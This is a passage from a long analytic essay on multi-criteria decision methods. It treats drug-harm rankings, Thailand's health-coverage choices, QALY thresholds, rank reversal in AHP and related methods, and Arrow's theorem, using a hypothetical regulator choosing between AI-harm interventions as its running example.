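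The British group judged harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly for the country as a whole. Caulkins and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing tobacco with GHB, a much rarer recreational drug. Both scored 37 out of 100 for harm to users, but for harm to others tobacco scored 17 and GHB scored 2. The weighted totals were 26 for tobacco and 19 for GHB, which makes tobacco look about a third more harmful. But Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, so if the two drugs are equally harmful per user, tobacco's total harm to its users is about 170 times as great.

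Changing the weights can't fix this. Tobacco and GHB would tie if all the weight were on harm to users, and tobacco would score 8.5 times as much as GHB if all of it were on harm to others, which is still far below 170 times. An anti-smoking campaigner who complained about tobacco's place in the ranking would therefore be right, whatever weights they held.

Adding the scores also goes wrong when harms interact. A substance that caused dependence but no other harm would be of no particular concern, and Caulkins and colleagues compare it to water. A deadly substance that nobody wanted to take would be like arsenic. The danger comes from a substance that both harms people and makes them dependent. With the British weights, a drug that scored 100 for dependence and zero for everything else would total 5.7, about the same as magic mushrooms. One that scored 100 only for toxicity would total 5.1.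 A drug with both properties would total 10.8, with nothing added for the combination.

Caulkins and colleagues also deny that experts should set the weights on the public's behalf. The group made a value judgement, not an estimate of how many people die, when it decided that deaths from toxicity should count 80% as much as indirect deaths, and scientists' values may differ from the electorate's. Nutt and colleagues had argued that weighting is best left to experts working towards consensus because it is a matter of judgement. But knowing how often heroin kills does not qualify someone to decide how bad a death is compared with a family breakdown.

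The group also left out benefits, as Nutt and colleagues acknowledge. Alcohol is legal partly because voters and politicians value the pleasure people get from it. A drinker who rejects the ranking because it omits this pleasure may still accept every score in it.

### Ranking harms and ranking decisions

Caulkins and colleagues argue that even if someone corrected all of this and produced a perfect ranking of drugs by total harm, a government still could not use it to decide which drugs to ban. The ranking would show which drug to choose if a government could remove all the harm from one drug, but a ban removes only some of the harm and adds new kinds. To decide whether to ban alcohol, for example, a government needs to compare the harm from alcohol when it is legal with the harm when it is banned, not with the harm from heroin.

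The harm a drug causes also depends on existing law. Prohibition is meant to reduce use, so an illegal drug may cause less total harm than a legal one partly because it is illegal. The totals alone therefore do not justify legalizing the first and banning the second. Prohibition also causes harms. Police and prison costs counted towards the British group's scores for economic cost, and small illegal methamphetamine laboratories cause pollution that would disappear if the drug were legal. Nutt and colleagues conceded that a model should ideally separate the harms of a drug from the harms of controlling it.

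Decisions about different drugs affect each other too. On the British totals, a rule banning every drug that scored above 40 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine. Crack is easy to make from powder cocaine, so the rule would in effect leave crack widely available.

Even the ranking of two drugs can depend on the policy. Caulkins and colleagues consider how the United States could reduce violence in Mexico. Legalizing cocaine would reduce it more than legalizing cannabis, but the order would reverse if the United States only stopped punishing users. Cannabis users might then grow more of their own and buy less from Mexican suppliers, while cocaine users would buy more from a supply chain that was still illegal.

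Nutt replied, in a quote carried by Medical Xpress, that the analysis "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". Every legal classification already reduces a drug's harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to working with such estimates. The Canadian researchers Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall sided with Nutt because governments were ignoring the evidence altogether and even a flawed scale would be a big improvement.

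That is a reasonable defence of using a simple scale. If ministers must put each drug in a class, it helps them to know that the present classes are almost unrelated to expert judgements of harm. But the defence doesn't justify mixing harm per user with total harm, since a total for the whole country would have been just as simple to read. The scale also doesn't help anyone predict what would happen if a drug moved to a different class.

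Caulkins and colleagues instead proposed publishing a harm matrix, a table with a column for each kind of harm and no overall total. Policymakers could see, for instance, that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to organs, while smoking rarely kills by overdose but kills hundreds of thousands through lung cancer and heart disease. Each drug would have at least two rows, one for harms under the present law and one for projected harms under a different law. They also suggested separate rows for street heroin and prescribed heroin, or for cocaine at $150 and $50 a gram.

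Readers of a matrix can apply their own weights, so no one is overruled by weights they weren't shown. But they still have to make a decision, and without a total it may be harder to see whose weights determined it. The projected rows also rely on forecasts, which are harder to check than records of past deaths.

### Four ways to regulate alcohol and cannabis

Rogeberg and colleagues scored laws instead of drugs. Over two meetings in 2015 and 2016, again with Nutt and Phillips guiding the discussion, a group of experts compared four regimes:

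- Absolute prohibition makes producing, selling, possessing and using the drug criminal offences.
- Decriminalization keeps production and sale illegal but removes criminal penalties for possession and use.
- State control allows legal use but restricts the market, for example through taxes, age limits and state shops.
- A free market treats the drug like any other consumer product, apart from an age limit.

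The group scored the regimes on 27 criteria. Besides health, these included individual liberty, state revenue, the influence of industry on government and the cost of enforcement. One criterion was whether a regime shifts people towards less harmful products, which accounts for some of the interaction between drugs that the earlier ranking left out.

State control came first for both drugs. For alcohol it scored 76, against 51 for decriminalization, 43 for a free market and 41 for prohibition. The group therefore thought a government should not ban alcohol, the most harmful drug in the 2010 ranking. It did expect prohibition to reduce drinking, and it scored prohibition better than state control on medical harm to users and on harm to others. But it also expected prohibition to turn drinkers into criminals, lose tax revenue, create a criminal industry and damage communities, and these four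 considerations outweighed the benefits.

Rogeberg and colleagues then checked how far the weights would have to change for another regime to overtake state control. For alcohol, prohibition would come first if the group's weight on health were roughly tripled. A free market would come first if the weight on crime were multiplied by four, or if the weight on the cost of introducing and enforcing the policy were multiplied by six. For cannabis, only a free market could overtake state control, and that would take four times the weight on crime or 15 times the weight on policy costs.

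Figures like these are useful to people whose weighting lost. A temperance campaigner can see that the disagreement over alcohol depends on whether health deserves three times the weight, as some campaigners would say it does. A campaigner against cannabis would learn that prohibition would not win even if health, or any other cluster of criteria, were given more weight.

But the tests changed only the weights. The cannabis campaigner may disagree with the group's forecast of what legalization would do, and the scores combine such forecasts with value judgements. Rogeberg and colleagues accept this criticism and suggest that experts first write down the likely consequences of each regime, so that different stakeholders can judge and weight them.

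The group's membership matters for the same reason. It included a senior analyst from the Transform Drug Policy Foundation, which campaigns for legal regulation, the director of the drugs charity Release, and a former chief constable. Phillips asked in the 2017 lecture whether the group had a "reformist bias". The definitions may also have favoured state control, since participants could imagine whatever mix of taxes and restrictions they thought would work, but had much less freedom when imagining the free market or prohibition.

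Lists of AI harms have the same limitation as lists of harmful drugs. A regulator that ranks AI-assisted terrorism above biased hiring still does not know whether the next million is better spent on pre-release testing or on audits of hiring software. It needs estimates of how much harm would occur with and without each intervention, and of each intervention's cost.

### How Thailand chooses health services

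Thailand's Universal Coverage Scheme pays for the health care of about three-quarters of the population out of the government's annual budget. Since 2002 a subcommittee has considered which new services to cover. At first it took proposals as they came, with no explicit criteria. This favoured elite groups with the right access, according to a policy brief from the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2019).

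The scheme changed the process in 2009. Marsh, Thokala and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, describe the steps. (HTA is health technology assessment, the study of whether a treatment is worth paying for.)

1. Seven groups nominate services: policymakers, health professionals, academics, industry, civil society, patients and the general public.
2. Researchers score the nominations on a set of criteria.
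3. A panel of stakeholders chooses which ones deserve a full study.
4. Researchers carry out the studies, including what each service would cost and how much health it would bring.
5. The subcommittee discusses the results and decides what to recommend.

In the first round the groups nominated 17 services, the panel chose nine for study, and the subcommittee recommended three. Suchonwanich (2018) reports 129 nominations from 2010 to 2015, of which 63 went on to assessment.

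Sakolsatayadhorn's presentation on the scheme lists criteria for choosing topics, including how common and severe the problem is, how well the service works, what illness costs households, and fairness to marginalized people and those with rare diseases. Cost-effectiveness and budget impact are considered later. Accounts differ on how formally the panel combines the criteria. Marsh and colleagues say policymakers supplied weights. *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies* (Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 36 studies and classed the Thai one as the only example in which a committee discussed the scores without calculating weighted totals.

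Discussion has an advantage over adding weighted scores because, as Marsh and colleagues point out, severity and effectiveness interact. Baltussen and colleagues give an example from South Korea, where stakeholders gave the clinical benefit of cancer drugs a weight of 22%. If the weighted scores are added, a drug with no clinical benefit could in principle still score 78 out of 100.

Thailand judges cost-effectiveness by the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent gain from longer or better life. For medicines, the benchmark is 160,000 baht per QALY, or about $5,300. *Defining the Benefit Package of Thailand Universal Coverage Scheme* (Tangcharoensathien, Patcharanarumol and colleagues, 2019) describes decisions that went against the cost-effectiveness results in both directions. Dialysis was not cost-effective and took a lot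 of money, but the cabinet approved it because paying for it privately could bankrupt a family and because Thailand's other two public insurance schemes already covered it. Dental implants were cost-effective, but the Universal Coverage Scheme left them out because only a few cities had the facilities.

People who wanted dental implants can at least see why they lost, and could reasonably ask for a new decision if more clinics start offering them. *Leaving no one behind*, a study of the nominations from 2010 to 2015, found that the process drew attention to gaps in care for vulnerable people that officials and experts rarely raised. It also reports that some of those proposals failed on value for money, affordability or feasibility. The right to nominate a service got these groups a hearing, and reasons if they lost, which is more than most of them had before 2009.

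### Why cost is not one more criterion

Thailand, unusually, left cost out of its criteria for choosing topics. Baltussen and colleagues found that 29 of the 36 studies they reviewed treated cost as a weighted criterion, giving cheaper services more points. Health economists object that scoring cost this way ignores opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money. *Opportunity costs in health care* (Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo, 2023) gives the example of adding a book to a full bookshelf, where the opportunity cost is the best book that no longer fits.

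A hypothetical agency has 100 million to spend and three services to choose from. The first two numerical columns show their benefits and costs. The agency weights benefit at 0.8 and cost at 0.2, with the cheapest services scoring 100 on cost and the most expensive scoring 0.

| Service | Benefit score | Cost | Weighted score | Cost per point of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 million | 80 | 1.00 million |
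| B | 60 | 50 million | 68 | 0.83 million |
| C | 55 | 50 million | 64 | 0.91 million |

Service A has the highest weighted score, so the agency spends its whole budget on it and gets 100 points of benefit. The same money would have bought both B and C, which together provide 115 points.

A weight on cost above 0.31 would have put B and C ahead of A. But the agency could have known to use such a weight only by first working out what else the money would buy, and the right weight would change with a different budget or different services. Baltussen and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect people to take all this into account when asked how important cost is.

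They recommend scoring the benefits alone and then dividing each service's cost by its benefit score. An agency with a fixed budget can then fund services in order, starting with the lowest cost per point, until the money runs out. This only works if a benefit score of zero means no benefit. If zero only means "worst of the options", as in the first section's example of AI interventions, dividing by the score gives a meaningless number.

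Leaving cost out of the scores does not help if the agency then ignores cost when choosing services. Colombia scored benefits this way between 2011 and 2013, using weights from a survey of 200 members of the public. According to Marsh and colleagues, Colombia added the best-performing services to the package until the budget ran out. In the example above, an agency that chose by benefit alone would still buy A.

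Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018) add two more objections in *Does MCDA Trump CEA?* (CEA is cost-effectiveness analysis). First, some studies use both cost and cost-effectiveness as criteria, which counts the same money twice. Second, an agency that credits a new service for fairness or for helping the severely ill should apply the same criteria to the services that the new one displaces. Otherwise it will tend to favour new services simply because nobody scored the old ones on those criteria.

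The disagreement is partly about how people use weighted criteria in practice. According to the Office of Health Economics in London, a newer paper finds the two approaches equivalent under reasonable assumptions, provided that analysts keep health and money as separate groups and compare them using an opportunity cost threshold. This supports the economists' main point, because the threshold has to reflect what the money would otherwise achieve.

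### Paying up to a threshold

Most agencies decide on one treatment at a time and never see the whole list. Several therefore use a threshold rule, under which they normally pay for a treatment if it costs less than a fixed amount per QALY. The Dutch agency's threshold depends on the severity of the disease. Baltussen and colleagues give its limits as €20,000 per QALY for mild conditions, €50,000 for severe ones and €80,000 for very severe ones. A committee then considers anything the rule leaves out.

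The Dutch limits are a kind of published weighting, since the agency will pay four times as much for the same gain in health when the patient is very severely ill. They also avoid the problem of adding severity and effectiveness together, because a drug that does not work produces no QALYs and so gets no credit for treating a severe disease. People with a mild condition may think the weighting is unfair, but they can see exactly what they would need to change.

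Setting the threshold is harder. *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* distinguishes thresholds based on what people would pay for better health from those based on opportunity cost, which is the health that patients lose when money moves to a new treatment. In *Qualitative Analysis of Introducing, Using and Changing Cost-effectiveness Thresholds*, Kittiratchakool, Teerawattananon and colleagues (2025) recount that Thailand has relied on national income and on surveys of what people would pay. They found that changes to the threshold had affected neither the prices companies proposed nor the decisions on which medicines to cover. Officials have also discussed a separate limit of 500,000 baht for expensive life-saving medicines with no alternative, but had not adopted it by August 2025.

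England's agency is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In 2026 the government raised NICE's standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, partly to support the life sciences sector. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated and expected the change to add three to five medicines a year. For very rare diseases, the threshold can be as high as £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

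Research suggests that the health service can produce a QALY for about £13,000 by spending on other care. If that is right, funding a medicine that costs £25,000 per QALY takes nearly two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. Patients waiting for a new medicine know who they are and can campaign for it. Those who lose out may never learn that it displaced their care, so they are unlikely to ask anyone to justify the decision. NICE still tells its committees to consider the opportunity cost of each recommendation.

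## When adding an option reverses the ranking

NICE compares each medicine with a fixed price per QALY, so a new medicine does not change how two older ones compare. Many scoring methods instead score each option against the others on the list, so adding or removing one option can reverse the order of two others even though nobody has changed their mind about either. This effect, called rank reversal, is hard for a regulator to justify to the group that lost, because neither the evidence nor the group's weighting explains the result.

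### Comparing options in pairs

Researchers first described the problem in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method that the American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. AHP produces an additive score, but both the weights and the scores come from comparing things two at a time. The Department for Communities and Local Government sets out the steps in its manual:

1. For each pair of criteria, ask which is more important and by how much. "Equally" counts as 1, "moderately more" as 3, "strongly" as 5, "very strongly" as 7 and "overwhelmingly" as 9. If the first criterion gets 5 against the second, the second gets 1/5 against the first.
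2. Turn the answers into weights that add up to 1. Saaty's method uses matrix algebra (the principal eigenvector of the table of answers). A simpler one takes the geometric mean of each row of the table and divides it by the total of these means.
3. Compare the options in pairs on each criterion in the same way. This gives every option a "priority" on that criterion, and the priorities also add up to 1.
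4. Multiply each priority by the criterion's weight and add up the results.

In the manual's example, the first of three criteria is rated 5 against the second and 9 against the third, and the second is rated 3 against the third. The geometric means are 3.56, 0.84 and 0.33, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. The ratings are not fully consistent, since the first criterion should be rated 15 (5 times 3) against the third and the scale stops at 9, but AHP tolerates some inconsistency.

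Such questions require people to judge importance before anyone has said how much the options differ, a mistake that swing weighting is meant to prevent. Most people still find the questions easy to answer.

The numbers assigned to verbal judgments can also change the ranking. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) discusses an exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned NASA station near the Moon. The astronauts said only which feature of each pair mattered more, or that the two tied, and NASA's procedure counted "more important" as 2. Among the six features that Mazurek and Calvo re-examined, this value puts trash removal just ahead of a table, although the astronauts preferred the table in a direct comparison. If "more important" counts as 4 instead, the table moves ahead. With geometric means, the two tie whichever number is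 used. This weakness is separate from rank reversal, because no feature was added or removed.

### Belton and Gear's copy

Belton and Gear (1983) gave the classic example of rank reversal in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. The example compares three options, A, B and C, on three equally weighted criteria. The middle columns of the table show how the options compare on each criterion. On the first, B is nine times as good as A or C.

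| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total with three options | Total with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D, a copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

With three options, B narrowly beats A. After someone adds D, which is identical to B, A wins easily.

This happens because AHP divides each number by its column total. On criterion 1, the total is 11 at first, so B gets 9/11 and A gets 1/11, a lead of 0.73 for B. Adding D, a copy of B, raises the total to 20 and cuts B's lead to 0.40. On criterion 2, where A is strong, D raises the total only from 11 to 12, so A's lead falls only from 0.73 to 0.67. Adding a copy of an option thus reduces the influence of the criteria that the option is good at. A point on criterion 1 used to count as much as a point on criterion 2, but with D included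 it counts for 60% as much, even though the assigned weights are still equal.

### Should a copy matter?

The argument that followed has lasted for decades. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviewed 130 articles on rank reversal, 99 of them about AHP.

In 1990 the decision analyst James Dyer argued that AHP's rankings were arbitrary, because the weights and the scores did not refer to the same range of performance. Critics also complain that rank reversal violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options should not depend on a third (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem has a similar condition). The Department for Communities and Local Government's manual calls the reversals "alarming" and explains them much as Dyer did.

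Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that a new option changes the decision and so can properly change the ranking. A copy may make the original less valuable, as when someone buying a painting wants it less after learning that the gallery has another fifty like it. Vargas also defended reversals as an acceptable feature of how people choose. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversal does not by itself invalidate the method, but that users have to work out which situations it suits.

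Saaty was right that copies sometimes matter, but this doesn't justify the result in Belton and Gear's example. If a stakeholder cares about rarity, it can be a criterion that other people can see and weight. AHP marks B down whether or not anyone cares about rarity. A testing scheme also doesn't become less useful because a regulator lists a second, identical one. The second scheme would add little if the regulator paid for both, but here it is choosing one.

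A new option can also reveal something about the old ones. If a cheap new audit shows that hiring software is easy to check, officials may think better of an older audit proposal. They should then change that proposal's score and explain why.

### Ordinary weighted scores can reverse too

Suppose a regulator compares two AI interventions with doing nothing. X would prevent 10 cyber incidents a year and spare 2,000 people a wrongful automated decision, such as a refused benefit claim. Y would prevent 4 incidents and spare 8,000 people. Doing nothing would achieve neither. The regulator scores each criterion from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, and stakeholders give equal weight to the swing from worst to best on each criterion.

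X scores 100 on incidents and 25 on wrongful decisions, for an average of 62.5. Y scores 40 and 100, for an average of 70, so Y ranks higher.

Then someone proposes Z, which would spare 20,000 people a wrongful decision but prevent no incidents. The best result on wrongful decisions is now 20,000, so the scores of X and Y on that criterion fall to 10 and 40. The second column of totals shows the results if the regulator keeps the equal weights.

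| Option | Before Z | With Z, old weights | With Z, re-set weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62.5 | 55 | 35.7 |
| Y | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Z | | 50 | 71.4 |

X now wins, although nobody has learned anything new about X or Y. X prevents six more incidents than Y, and Y spares 6,000 more people than X, so X should win only if preventing one incident is worth more than sparing 1,000 people. At first, equal weights meant that preventing 10 incidents counted as much as sparing 8,000 people, or 800 people per incident. By keeping the weights equal on the new scale, the regulator raised that value to 2,000 people per incident, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

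To keep the original trade-off, the regulator has to give wrongful decisions, which have the wider swing, 2.5 times the weight of incidents. The weights become 5/7 for wrongful decisions and 2/7 for incidents. Z now ranks first, and Y ranks above X again. With the old weights, the regulator would therefore also have missed the best option by the stakeholders' own values.

A relative scale runs from the worst option on the list to the best. A fixed scale runs between two levels that the regulator chooses independently of the list, such as 0 and 20,000 people. If the regulator had used that range from the start and asked for weights to match, Y would have beaten X by 40 to 35.7 before and after Z was added. If a later proposal would spare 30,000 people, the regulator can score it at 150 without changing anything else.

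The British drug ranking scored each criterion on a scale with a fixed zero and a top set by the worst drug on the list. Removing alcohol would move the top of the scale on every criterion where alcohol was worst, so the group would have to set those weights again.

### Repairs to AHP

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each option's number by the highest in its column instead of by the column's total. Adding a copy of B then leaves the existing scores unchanged, because the highest number in each column stays the same, and B still leads A by 0.70 to 0.67. Saaty later included much the same procedure in AHP as its "ideal mode".

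According to Aires and Ferreira, Saaty and Vargas objected in 1984 that this version could also reverse rankings, and Belton and Gear replied a year later that it would not if users adjusted the weights. The example of X, Y and Z supports both claims. Because doing nothing scores zero, dividing by the best result gives the same scores as the scale from 0 to 100, so adding Z reverses the ranking of X and Y under the old weights but not under the re-set ones. The ideal mode therefore prevents reversals when a copy is added, but not when the new option does better than anything already on the list.

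In "referenced AHP", a 1989 variant, users change the weights whenever they add or remove an option. In Belton and Gear's example, this puts B back ahead of A, 0.32 to 0.31. AHP also has an "absolute" mode, in which people rate each option without making the ratings add up to 1.

Multiplicative AHP also avoids the problem. It raises each of an option's results to the power of that criterion's weight, then multiplies these powers instead of adding them. Rescaling a criterion therefore multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the order cannot change. But a zero on any criterion makes the score zero, so Z would tie with doing nothing even though it would spare 20,000 people a wrongful decision. This makes the method unsuitable for a regulator comparing specialized interventions, many of which do nothing about some harms.

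### How often rankings reverse

Adding an option can also reverse rankings in other popular methods. TOPSIS ranks options by how close they are to an imaginary option with the best value on every criterion and how far they are from one with the worst values. Those values come from the options on the list, so adding an option with extreme values can move both reference points.

PROMETHEE II can reverse a ranking even if every scale is fixed. It gives each pair of options a strength of preference between 0 and 1. An option's net score is the average strength with which it beats the others, minus the average strength with which they beat it. *Evaluating the PROMETHEE II ranking quality* (Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet, 2026) gives an example in which the first option beats the second with strength 1, the second beats the third with strength 1, and the third beats the first with strength 0.5.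 The net scores are 0.25, 0 and −0.25, so the first ranks top and the third ranks last. If the second option is removed, only the comparison between the first and the third remains, so the third ranks above the first.

Coquelet and colleagues also applied PROMETHEE II to the data behind some well-known international rankings and measured the share of pairs subject to reversal. The share was 23% for the Human Development Index, 30% for a ranking of universities, 49% for the Environmental Performance Index and 65% for the World Happiness Index.

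Those figures sound worse than they are, because long lists contain many near-ties. *A new threshold for the detection of possible rank reversal occurrences* (Dejaegere and De Smet, 2022) builds on earlier findings that only options with similar net scores can swap. Removing one of n options cannot swap two others whose net scores differ by more than 2/(n − 1). With 21 options, this threshold is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The threshold is higher for shorter lists. With three options it is 1, so the gap of 0.5 between first and last in the example does not rule out a swap.

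ELECTRE, a family of ranking methods, places one option above another if criteria with enough total weight favour it and no criterion counts too strongly against it. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) replaced a non-winning option with a worse one and found that the winner sometimes changed. Aires and Ferreira report that this happened in six of ten real published cases. Defenders of ELECTRE responded that such results show the method's limits but don't invalidate it. That response may satisfy an analyst who wants a rough shortlist, but it would be hard to explain to a group why its proposal lost first place when a losing proposal was made worse.

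The rate of reversal for each method varies between simulations. In a 1998 simulation that Aires and Ferreira describe, simple weighted scoring never reversed the ranking when the researchers added an option. TOPSIS reversed it less often than four versions of AHP, and ELECTRE reversed it most often. Reversals were also more common in longer lists. But a 2009 study produced reversals with simple weighted scoring too. The difference probably depends on whether analysts rescale the scores when the list changes.

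### AI assessments that use these methods

In *Validating an AHP-Based Decision-Support Framework for AI Adoption in Public Administration*, Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026) used experts' pairwise comparisons to weight the conditions that make a municipality ready for AI, such as skills, data and leadership. They then scored three real organizations and five invented ones with five other methods, including TOPSIS, and found that the rankings largely agreed. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of method, but it does not show whether adding a ninth organization would change the order of the other eight.

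Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) ranked ten AI models for a hypothetical medical institution on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They used five methods, including AHP, TOPSIS and PROMETHEE, and examined how the rankings changed across four sets of weights. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) also varies the weights to find the point at which accuracy outweighs privacy or fairness in the choice of a diagnostic system. It adds a rule that, before any scoring, users should exclude or reconsider options that breach minimum standards on values such as dignity and privacy.

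The main robustness checks in these three frameworks therefore change the weights or the method, not the list of options. Testing the weights can show stakeholders whether other values would have produced a different winner, but not whether leaving out a hopeless option would have.

Adding an entry to a list of risks may also change how the risks rank. For *Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025), 15 developers, 15 policymakers and 15 end users judged how strongly each of 14 risks from generative AI influences each of the others. The paper uses a method called grey DEMATEL to work out from these answers which risks drive the rest. A risk's influence depends on what else is on the list, so splitting "output bias" into two entries could make its causes look more important.

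### Whoever controls the list

When the regulator in the first section averaged its groups' weightings, the three interventions tied. Suppose its lawyers now say that it has no power over competition and worker protection, so it drops that intervention and rescales the other two. Each pair in the table lists the score for testing first, then the score for redress.

| Group | All three interventions | Two left, old weights | Two left, re-set weights |
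|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 70, 45 | 50, 50 | 67, 33 |
| Consumer advocates | 35, 70 | 10, 90 | 18, 82 |
| Labour representatives | 45, 35 | 40, 60 | 57, 43 |
| Average | 50, 50 | 33, 67 | 47, 53 |

With the old weights, the labour representatives appear to prefer redress when they actually prefer testing, and the officials appear indifferent between the two. Redress wins easily on average.

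Re-setting the weights restores each group's order, but redress still ranks first on average. The range shrank by half on harm to individuals and concentration of power, the two criteria that matter most to the consumer advocates. When each group rescales its re-set weights to total 1, the consumer advocates' weights grow the most, and so does their influence on the average. If the regulator keeps the original scales, the two interventions stay tied, and it has to choose between them openly.

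An official who wants X to beat Y could exploit this by proposing Z and counting on nobody to re-set the weights, while looking generous toward people harmed by automated decisions. Consumer advocates who proposed Z in good faith could defeat Y by accident. De Smet (2016) warns that PROMETHEE may be open to manipulation. Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) worked out how to identify a third option that would reverse the ranking of a chosen pair, which raises the question of whether someone could design such an option deliberately.

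Nobody needs bad intentions for a list to change partway through, as Nirex's did when Sellafield B joined it late.

The best protection is to fix the scales before anyone knows which options will be listed, because the choice of range also affects each group's influence. The regulator should then ask for weights on those ranges and publish the trade-offs they imply in ordinary units, such as 800 people per cyber incident. Stakeholders can compare that figure with their own, and it stays the same even if someone later proposes new options.

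The list of options also needs rules. Open nominations, like Thailand's for health services, make it harder for one group to control what the others compare. A regulator could also set one closing date for all nominations and publish a reason for each removal. It should screen out illegal or unworkable options before scoring the rest, so that they can't stretch a relative scale. Mazurek and Calvo also recommend looking for near-duplicates and grouping them. CoRWM's 14 variants came from only four basic options, so grouping would have mattered if it had used Saaty's original method. But grouping is also a judgement, and someone whose proposal is merged into a group should have a chance to object.

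Finally, the regulator can remove each option in turn, recalculate, and publish any change in the order of the rest. *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal* (Jiang, Liao and De Baets, 2024) tested 30 versions of 12 methods. It found that for methods that score options on each criterion, removing the first or last option is more likely to cause a reversal than removing one from the middle. The opposite is true for methods based on pairwise comparisons. If removing an option makes two leading options swap places, the regulator should treat those two as tied and give some other reason for choosing between them.

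## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Fixed scales and a settled list of options protect a regulator from rank reversal, but they don't help when stakeholders want different things. The hypothetical regulator's three groups rank its interventions as follows, with each group's additive scores in brackets. ("Competition measures" is short for competition and worker protection.)

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
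|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Testing (70) | Redress (45) | Competition measures (35) |
| Consumer advocates | Redress (70) | Competition measures (45) | Testing (35) |
| Labour representatives | Competition measures (70) | Testing (45) | Redress (35) |

These rankings produce the majority cycle from the first section, in which testing beats redress, redress beats competition measures, and competition measures beat testing. Whichever intervention the regulator picks, two groups prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

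Voting in rounds hides the cycle without removing it. If the groups first choose between testing and redress, testing wins and then loses to competition measures. If they start with redress and competition measures, redress wins and then loses to testing. If they start with competition measures and testing, competition measures win and then lose to redress. The intervention left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting effectively decides the outcome.

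### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that one might expect of any procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings the groups turn out to have.
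- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every group strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single group whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each group orders those two.

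With three or more options and at least two groups, no procedure meets all five. (The independence condition is a close relative of immunity to rank reversal. It keeps the list of options fixed and asks what happens when people change their minds about a third one.)

The usual proof uses the concept of a decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive on a pair of options if the collective ranking of that pair matches the coalition's even when everyone else disagrees.

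A coalition that is decisive on one pair of interventions is decisive on every pair. Suppose a coalition is decisive for testing over redress. Let its members rank testing first, redress second and competition measures third, and let everyone outside it rank redress first. The collective ranking puts testing above redress because the coalition is decisive, and redress above competition measures because everyone agrees on that. To be consistent, it must also put testing above competition measures. But outsiders could have ordered testing and competition measures either way, and by independence the collective order of those two depends only on how people rank them against each other. So the coalition is decisive for testing over competition measures too, and similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

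The next step shrinks the coalition. Suppose the security officials and the consumer advocates are decisive together, and the three groups hold the rankings in the table. Both members of the coalition prefer redress to competition measures, so the collective ranking places redress above competition measures. If it also places testing above competition measures, the officials prevail against both other groups. If it doesn't, testing is below redress, and the consumer advocates prevail against both other groups. Either way, one group is decisive on one pair, and so on every pair, which makes it a dictator. With more groups, the same split can be repeated until one member is left. There is always a coalition to start from, because weak Pareto makes all the groups together decisive.

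Procedures that people actually use give up one of the conditions, most often independence. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points for its place in each ranking, but it leaves this regulator's three interventions tied because each is ranked first, second and last once. Relaxing the demand for a full ranking doesn't help much either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if strict preferences must still be consistent but ties need not be, the only procedures left give a veto to every member of some subset of the stakeholders. If that subset included all three groups, no intervention would rank above any other.

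Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should use voting theory when people give conflicting judgements of how a model should behave. In its example, 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count picks one, instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks another, and ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, picks the third. A regulator that plans to use voting should therefore choose the rule before it sees the rankings. Otherwise a losing group can reasonably suspect that the regulator chose the rule to get the winner it wanted.

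### Criteria as voters

Arrow's theorem can apply to MCDA in two ways, depending on what counts as a voter. So far the voters have been groups, but each criterion also ranks the interventions, so the criteria can be treated as voters too. On catastrophic misuse, testing scores best, followed by competition measures and then redress. On harm to individuals, the order is redress, testing, competition measures. On concentration of power, it is competition measures, redress, testing.

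These rankings also produce a majority cycle, but in the opposite direction. Redress beats testing on two of the three criteria, although two of the three groups prefer testing, and the same conflict occurs in the other two pairs. An official who defended a choice on the grounds that it wins on most criteria would always contradict most of the stakeholders.

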